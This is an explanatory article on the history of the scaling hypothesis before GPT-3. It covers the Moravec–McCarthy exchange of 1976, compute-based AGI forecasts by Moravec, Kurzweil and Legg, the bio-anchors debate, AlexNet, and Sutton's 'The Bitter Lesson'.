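# Intellectual precursors of the scaling hypothesis before GPT-3

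## What is the scaling hypothesis, and how did the argument over computing power begin?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that training ever larger simple neural networks, with more data and more computing power, is enough to produce general intelligence, roughly the full range of what a human mind can do. It drew wide attention after May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model whose new abilities seemed to come almost entirely from its size. Parts of the idea are much older. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had argued for decades over whether their field lacked ideas or computing power. One of the clearest exchanges was at Stanford in May 1976, between Hans Moravec, a graduate student, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field.

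### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. These weights are the network's parameters, and the network's size is the number of parameters it has. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to knobs. In training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how wrong the output was and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it.

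Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. According to Our World in Data, data, parameters and compute tend to grow together because a larger body of text contains more patterns, a network needs more parameters to learn them, and the additional text and parameters both require more compute.

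### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported training it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The team described its method as a fairly straightforward increase in the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training.

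GPT-3 was new in how people could use it. Researchers had normally fine-tuned a language model for a particular job by collecting thousands of labeled examples and training the model further on them, which changed its parameters. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged. They put an instruction and some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt and let the model continue the text. If the prompt listed a few English words with their French translations and ended with an untranslated English word, GPT-3 would supply the translation.

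On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples in the prompt, ahead of the best fine-tuned systems. Elsewhere it lagged. On Natural Questions, a similar test built on finer-grained facts, it reached 29.9% where a much smaller fine-tuned model had 36.6%, and it struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The result that bears most directly on scale came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Other researchers had noticed that a recent doubling of model size bought only 1.5% there, and had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples, more than 18 points above the previous record. (Some LAMBADA passages had slipped into the training text. The team checked, and found a negligible effect.)

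Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Scores rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples, so the larger models were apparently better at learning a task from the prompt. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this behavior was mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a workshop where experts found it remarkable that such abilities emerged merely from a bigger model and more text.

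### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen set out the strong scaling hypothesis in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It starts from a network design that researchers can enlarge more or less uniformly, much as a human brain resembles a scaled-up primate brain. Gwern argued that once researchers have such a design, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest remaining way to do well on all the tasks and data.

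The scaling hypothesis holds that large networks trained on enough data learn general procedures because these become the easiest way to reduce error. A network learning to predict text first picks up letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together, and each of these easily removes a good deal of error. The remaining errors include mistakes like expecting ice cream in a freezer to melt, which more letter-counting will not fix. Similarly, memorizing a few thousand sums takes less of a network's capacity than learning to add, but text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to memorize, so at some point learning to add takes less capacity. On this account, small networks with little data learn shortcuts because shortcuts are good enough.

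Gwern concedes that this argument never seemed convincing in advance, since the necessary text might not exist or the networks might stall at some mediocre level. When Gwern first took an interest in AI in 2004, the scaling advocates' case "smacked of numerology", nobody had general algorithms that improved with more compute, and Gwern was highly skeptical. Even in 2020 Gwern expected returns to fade by around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 went well past that size with no visible fading, and Gwern concluded of the advocates that "I was wrong and they were right". Few people agreed at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls that the GPT-3 paper arrived to "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that opinion turned only after people had spent months trying the model.

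The weak scaling hypothesis is Gwern's name for the rival view that scale is necessary but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Each module may improve greatly with size, but somebody has to invent it first. Gwern attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to explain why it had not built GPT-3 despite being richer than OpenAI. This is an outsider's interpretation of DeepMind's behavior, but the distinction between the two hypotheses is useful regardless of who held them.

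Later accounts of the scaling hypothesis tend to merge three different ideas from before 2020. The first, held by Moravec and others, is that human-level AI will arrive at about the time computers match the processing power of the brain. The second is that general methods able to use more compute end up beating the rules and strategies that researchers write into a system themselves. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is the best-known statement of this idea. The third comes from several groups that measured error and found that it falls predictably as networks and their training data grow.

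A person could accept any of these three claims and still reject the scaling hypothesis. Hardware might determine when AI arrives only because researchers need fast machines to discover a long series of separate algorithms, which is the weak view. General methods might always outperform hand-built knowledge, yet someone might still have to invent a new general method for each problem. Error might fall predictably, but a curve that predicts how well a larger model will guess the next word doesn't show which skills the model will have. When asked what a future scaled-up model would learn, Gwern answered "I don't know." Even together, the three claims don't imply that a low enough error on ordinary data amounts to general intelligence.

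### Moravec's case for raw power

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), an essay dated May 12, is an early and unusually blunt source for the hardware claim. Moravec thought AI's results were disappointing simply because computers were about a million times too weak.

Moravec began his argument with animals, reasoning that if intelligence had evolved more than once, it need not be so difficult to build. Octopuses and humans descend from something like a hydra, a creature with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves, and their intelligence evolved after the two lines split. The octopus has a ring-shaped brain around its esophagus, and its eyes evolved separately from ours. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus is shown a lobster in a corked fishbowl, retreats to its lair several times in frustration, then comes out, grips the bowl and pulls the cork. Birds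 are also capable of some kinds of learning that depend on the cortex in mammals, but they use forebrain regions that mammals lack.

This is decent evidence that intelligence does not depend on one lucky arrangement of parts, but weaker evidence that it comes from the number of parts. Moravec ranked animals by their number of neurons, from a thousand in a slug to a million in a bee and a hundred billion in the most intelligent species. But he also stressed that where biologists had traced the wiring, they found neurons in "efficient, clever, assemblies", which evolution had taken a billion years to produce.

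His second argument was an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before engineers managed it, but engineers without a powerful enough engine found it heartbreakingly difficult. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. It therefore made sense to get something clumsy into the air first and refine the aerodynamics afterward, and he thought AI researchers were doing the reverse. He claimed that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that they were too slow for any existing computer, so researchers spent their careers looking for more efficient solutions that might not exist.

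To measure the shortage Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, which had cost about half a million dollars new. The optic nerve has a million fibers, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels, refreshed ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, so he credited it with a thousand operations on each picture:

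- human vision: 10 pictures × 1,000 operations = 10,000 million-pixel operations per second
- PDP-10: one such operation in 160 seconds
- ratio: 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec cut the requirement roughly tenfold, to about 100,000 PDP-10s, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, again gave a roughly millionfold gap.

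The figures are less certain than they look, because they rest on the assumption that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina and depend heavily on how the machine is programmed. Moravec noted that programs in Lisp, the language AI researchers favored, would need 10 to 100 times as many computers. Moravec (1977) reworked the essay in *Intelligent Machines* and added that "perhaps only one" PDP-10 would do if engineers rewired the components for this one job. His estimates therefore ranged from one machine to ten million.

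He nevertheless used it to forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy human equivalence. (His later estimates moved the date to the 2020s.) He said that others in the field had once suspected the shortage too but had dismissed the thought, partly because saying so might lose them funding and partly from snobbery. In his account, influential researchers wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and disdained the suggestion that their problems were ones of engineering and scale.

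In the year-end essay *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Albanie (2025) credits Moravec with a "Compute Theory of Everything" half a century ahead of its time. The label fits Moravec's slogans better than his proposal, which was to build a bank of up to a million ordinary processors that people would program in variants of Lisp and Algol. He expected progress to come from running many competing schemes and comparing them, along with "occasional insights into sub-problems". Nothing in the design learns its abilities from data, and in Gwern's terms it is closer to the weak hypothesis than to the strong one.

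### McCarthy's reply

According to Saildart, an archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer files, McCarthy ran AI research at Stanford and had coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a summer workshop in 1956. The archive also holds his reply to Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, which is about a page long and dated May 29, 1976.

He doubted the conclusion because, with the ideas then current in AI, even a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for, might not produce human-level intelligence or vision. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He considered it a fallacy to favor neural nets because animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can, though he acknowledged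 that he might have misread Moravec on this point. He called the statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems are known "simply false".

McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power, but he denied that anybody yet knew what to do with it.

His best point used Moravec's own arithmetic. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture completely. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 model would take under nine hours. A slow computer can still run a known method, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single photograph over a weekend.

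The 1977 version of Moravec's essay repeats the sentence about brute-force solutions word for word and still gives no such solution for vision, but it offers a better reason for wanting speed. Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles by television camera, and it needed several minutes for each frame. To learn whether a change had helped, he had to process tens of frames, which took hours. He could not reasonably try ideas that slowed the program tenfold or more. McCarthy's weekend would test a finished method, but someone still looking for the method needs hundreds of such runs and can't easily tell whether they are short of computing power or ideas.

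More than thirty years later, McCarthy (2007) still held in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", though nobody has written the program he had in mind. When a machine needed a great deal of computation to match a person, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the mechanism involved.

GPT-3 offers a rough check on the numbers in the dispute. Gwern gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3,640 days of work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second. If one generously counts each instruction as a floating-point operation, Moravec's million PDP-10s would have taken about 10,000 years to train GPT-3, and the billion that McCarthy thought might not suffice would have taken about ten. But Moravec had estimated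 the power needed to run a mind that was already programmed, not the computing needed to learn one from data. McCarthy's doubt concerned the ideas of 1976, and the comparison with GPT-3 cannot settle it, because GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of network introduced in 2017.

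## How did Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg derive dates for human-level AI from computer speed?

To date human-level AI from computer speed, a forecaster has to estimate how much calculation a brain does, then predict when an affordable computer will do as much. Moravec made a rough attempt in 1976. Over the next few decades, he, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used better data and all arrived at dates in or near the 2020s.

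### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. As in 1976, he took the eye's output to be a million signals ten times a second, but he now treated each one as marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. In MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, the calculation runs:

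- one image: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions
- the retina: 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS
- the brain, about 100,000 times as large: 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, which assumes that brain tissue does as much useful calculation as the same volume of retina. The result works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

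Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialized chips examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible. The check could have failed badly only if Deep Blue had needed more computing power than the estimate for the whole brain.

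Moravec derived a date by estimating when this much computing power would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a 1997 personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it needed about twenty more doublings. These would take until 2017 at one year per doubling, 2027 at 18 months and 2037 at two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the required power before 2030.

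Moravec also had to explain why AI had achieved so little in its first fifty years. He argued that AI researchers had not benefited from faster machines until the 1990s. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs had only about 1 MIPS throughout, because laboratories replaced a few shared machines costing millions of dollars with many cheap ones. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read print, recognize speech and drive long distances. The timing supports Moravec, but compute wasn't the only factor. Sphinx II, one of the speech recognizers he cited, had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings.

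Moravec's 1998 paper is closer to the scaling hypothesis than his 1976 essay because it gives learning a central place. He observed that the best vision programs were carefully handmade at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS had so many parameters that a learning program could set them better than an "overburdened programmer". Programs for reading print also moved from hand design to learning. At 10 MIPS they used handmade detectors for the parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest learned everything from examples.

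Moravec expected manufacturers to do the training on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, and then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. Companies now build language models in much the same way, with one expensive training run and many copies. But his estimate of 100 million MIPS, like his 1976 figures, did not include the computing needed for training.

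Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed over thirty years:

| Time of estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
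| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Mid-1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold when he began to work from the retina, and tenfold again when he scaled up by volume instead of neuron count, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Over the same period, his predicted date for human-level AI slipped by about 45 years, mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. He had first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo program, and when nobody funded one, he waited for the hardware to become cheap. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the higher brain estimate accounts for about ten years of the delay, and the drop in budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 accounts for more than thirty.

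The forecast therefore depended heavily on who would pay. In 1998 Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to creating one artificial person when there were millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". His point about copying weakens this argument, because the cost of one large training run can be spread over every copy. OpenAI later spent more than $100 million training GPT-4.

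### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote.

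He explained the curve with a feedback model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people gain new knowledge in proportion to the computing they do. If they spend a constant amount on computers, W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. But spending, N, was also growing exponentially, which gives:

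growth of W per year = constant × N × W

The percentage growth rate of W now rises with N, so it also increases exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth and fitted the following curve to his data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. This gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. His projection reached that speed around 2023, though later in the same essay he expected personal computers to match the brain by around 2020. The projection also assumed that computers would do neural-network calculations at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary calculations, which brought the projected date forward by about six years.

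Kurzweil wasn't troubled by the uncertainty about the brain, because if computers double in power every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years. The date therefore depends most on the growth rate, which he expected to keep rising even after transistors stopped shrinking. He thought that would happen by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would then take over.

Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he expected to get the software mainly by copying the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and he thought that by around 2030 robots the size of blood cells could map the brain from inside its capillaries. Engineers would not need to reproduce every connection, because much of the brain's structure is repetitive. He reasoned that the genome specifies the brain's initial design in about 100 million bytes once the redundancy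 is removed. He also cited a working computer model of part of the human auditory system as evidence that researchers could turn brain data into programs.

Kurzweil expanded the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which used a slightly lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^16 calculations per second. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which an AI will be able to do everything a human can. That date allows several years after the hardware arrives for brain research to produce the software. He predicted the Singularity for 2045, when people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

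So far, brain scanning has not supplied the algorithms. Kurzweil came closer to what happened in another passage of the 2001 essay. He expected computers to be able to read with understanding by the 2010s, and people could then have them read "all of the world's literature".

### Legg's probability distribution

Shane Legg, then a researcher at University College London, published his forecast in December 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he plotted fifty years of the fastest supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK, a standard test measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). He predicted that the fastest machine would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030.

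He concluded that compute was unlikely to hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." Faster computers would help researchers search for those algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. This is close to what Gwern later called the weak scaling hypothesis.

Legg based his optimism about algorithms largely on neuroscience. Experts told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was much harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network) and related methods would be able to do what the cortex does. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported on a talk that October in which Legg described research groups getting promising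 results from brain-like designs in the early 2020s and only then gaining access to the largest supercomputers.

His single most likely year for human-level AGI was 2025, and his average was 2028. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, a lopsided distribution with a long tail of late dates. For a log-normal distribution the mode (the likeliest value), the median and the mean obey a simple rule:

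median³ = mean² × mode

Legg's distribution has a mode of 15 years and a mean of 18, counted from the start of 2010. Its median is the cube root of 18 × 18 × 15, or about 16.9 years, so he thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before 2027 as after it. The distribution puts 90% of the probability between about 2020 and 2040, a little later than the range he had given.

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, challenged that range in the comments. He argued that other people with similar knowledge did not seem to share Legg's dates, so Legg needed a good explanation for their disagreement to be 90% confident in an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert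 in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," but said he thought cognitive science had little to offer AGI, which doesn't really address Shulman's objection. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which puts much more probability on a late arrival.

At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them all. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could describe images, hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

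Legg's date has barely moved since. In a December 2025 interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50 percent chance that an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do would exist by 2028. He expected full AGI, which could also do exceptional things such as devise new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

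### How the hardware forecasts fared

Legg's supercomputer forecast was about two years early. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 0.44 × 10^18 FLOPS on LINPACK, and the American Frontier became the first to pass 10^18 in May 2022. Progress then slowed, and the leader in November 2025, El Capitan, reached 1.8 × 10^18, far below the 10^20 that Legg expected before 2030. But LINPACK requires high-precision arithmetic, and neural networks can run at much lower precision. At 16-bit precision, the 100,000 Nvidia chips that the AI company xAI installed in its Colossus data center in 2024 already had a combined peak of about 10^20 FLOPS.

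Moravec's forecast did better. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 and can perform about 10^14 single-precision operations a second. That matches his estimate of the brain's computing speed before his deadline, at twice the price he predicted. This comparison favors Moravec, because it counts each arithmetic operation as a full instruction, and graphics chips are fast only when they can do thousands of similar operations at once. A home computer's main processor runs at some hundreds of thousands of MIPS, so his estimate is a few hundred times higher.

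Kurzweil was much too optimistic. At the price of that card, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 operations a second in 2025, some 400 times less than he had expected for 2023. Using lower precision narrows the gap, but the gap is still more than tenfold. The growth rate his forecast depended on had stopped rising. Until the mid-2000s, transistors used proportionally less power as they shrank, so chips could run faster without overheating. After that ended, computing kept getting cheaper, but more slowly.

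Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would need about 100 years to perform that many, and one running at Kurzweil's would need about six months. The units are not really comparable, but a forecaster could not have used either estimate to predict how much training a system like GPT-3 would need.

### The dispute over brain-based dates

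In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, directly estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI. She derived a separate estimate from each of several biological anchors, including the power of the human brain and the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. She then averaged the estimates and projected when developers could afford that much compute. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she concluded that there was a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

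In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected all such estimates, from Moravec's to Cotra's. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He thought that before computers reached the estimated level, some new method would probably change how much computation AGI required.

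Yudkowsky's essay opens with an imaginary Moravec announcing in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Several commenters objected that this misrepresented Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for strong AI before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. Gwern added that Moravec thought the research could properly begin only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised a failing argument between 1988 and 1998. Moravec's own account shows that his predicted dates did move later, but mostly before 1988, and he never promised AI for 2010 in his books.

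Shulman defended the method. The number of AI researchers had grown by only a few orders of magnitude and the compute available to AI by many more, so he thought compute explained more of the progress and should count most in a forecast. He acknowledged that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule, but noted that the boom had come at roughly the level of computing power Moravec had pointed to. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

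Chess offers some evidence for both of them. Christiano estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the same win more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware mattered more on that comparison, but no practical amount of it would have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so faster computers can't guarantee that a method will keep improving.

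The argument resumed in 2026 because Cotra's median forecast seemed too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) blamed her growth rates, above all her assumption that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when later data suggested about 200%. A successor to her model gives 2030 once the rates are corrected. Alexander added that the stranger anchors had hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest canceled out and left the human-brain anchor near the middle.

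*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that a method that admits irrelevant numbers gives no reason to trust the rest. More than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, which has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. Moravec's simpler calculation avoids this criticism but not Yudkowsky's more basic one, because Moravec never showed that a machine as fast as a brain would be enough to find or train the right program. The corrected date of 2030 does not vindicate the brain anchor yet either, because Alexander judged the date by how well it matched other forecasters' opinions in early 2026, and many of them were extrapolating from the same compute trends.

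## What did AlexNet and "The Bitter Lesson" show about scale and hand-built knowledge?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg estimated when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI, but they could not say what program the computers should run. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers that a large network trained on many examples could outperform systems built on features that experts designed by hand. Seven years later, in "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error with rewards), argued that this had happened repeatedly throughout AI.

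### Image recognition before AlexNet

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. If a cat moves slightly to the left or the light dims, nearly all the numbers change, so comparing pixels directly works badly. Before 2012, most researchers first designed a procedure to convert each image into features, which are measurements that should stay much the same when the position or lighting changes. A fairly simple program called a classifier then learned from labeled images which features went with which objects.

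The best-known features came from SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT picks out small patches of an image, divides each patch into a four-by-four grid, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch. Another procedure combined the numbers from all the patches into one long list for the classifier. No classifier could recover information that SIFT had discarded, such as color.

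### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced both stages with a single network that learned its own features from the pixels. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that workers hired online had sorted into about 22,000 categories. The annual ImageNet contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each program could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

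The AlexNet team's winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several kinds of hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images still beat the runner-up, with an error of 18.2%.

AlexNet has eight layers and 60 million parameters. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. After training, some of these filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to patches of color, so the network had learned something like the edge measurements that Lowe designed.

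KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) describes AlexNet's design as not much different from that of LeNet-5, a seven-layer network from 1998 that read handwritten digits. But AlexNet had about a thousand times as many parameters. Its team could train a network this large because ImageNet supplied enough labeled pictures and Krizhevsky had written fast convolution code for graphics processors. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics processors, so AlexNet's main novelty was doing this on ImageNet's scale.

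Krizhevsky and colleagues also needed some recent methods. In many older networks, each unit passed its summed input through a curve that flattens at both ends, and learning is slow on the flat parts. AlexNet's units instead output max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. In a test, a smaller network with this change reached a given training error six times as fast.

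The other danger was overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far too few to determine the values of 60 million parameters. The team used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. They also varied the colors of the pictures and trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies, which made the training set 2,048 times larger.

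AlexNet therefore owed its success to better methods as well as to scale. Its depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. But nearly all the new methods were general and contained no knowledge of particular objects, such as cats or cars. The team reported that results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and that all their experiments suggested they could do better simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets. Their claim was about image recognition, and they gave no formula for how fast the error would fall.

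### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019) claimed in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His explanation begins with the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to treat the power of their computers as fixed because it doesn't change much during one project. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows fourfold over a three-year project but about a hundredfold over ten years.

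While compute is fixed, one of the few ways to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Later the program stops improving, partly because the added knowledge makes it more complicated and less able to use faster machines. Eventually a method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Sutton named two such methods, search (trying many possibilities and comparing them) and learning. Researchers could in principle pursue both human knowledge and computation, but he observed that time spent on one leaves less for the other.

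Sutton also expected the pattern to continue. He thought the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space and objects, were endlessly complex because the world is, so nobody would ever finish writing them down. He argued that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", which let a program find this complexity for itself. Moravec had noticed in 1998 that learning was displacing hand-coding as computers became faster, but Sutton turned the observation into advice about which research to do.

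### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess mainly through deep search. Sutton recalled that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed and objected that people don't play by brute force. But Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge of chess. IBM's engineers built about 8,000 chess features into the way it evaluated positions, and grandmasters helped with its openings.

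Go is a better example. A player has around 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search. In Sutton's view, these efforts proved irrelevant or worse once programs could search effectively at scale. Programs also played against themselves to learn how likely each position was to lead to a win. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, knowing little more than the rules, and beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none.

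Sutton's speech recognition example was a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of unseen states and use recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Sutton wrote that the statistical methods won, but this simplifies what happened. Harpy, the most successful system in the program, searched a network of about 15,000 states that its builders had filled with knowledge of grammar and pronunciation. Statistical training took over mainly in the 1980s, and neural networks later relied on even less human knowledge.

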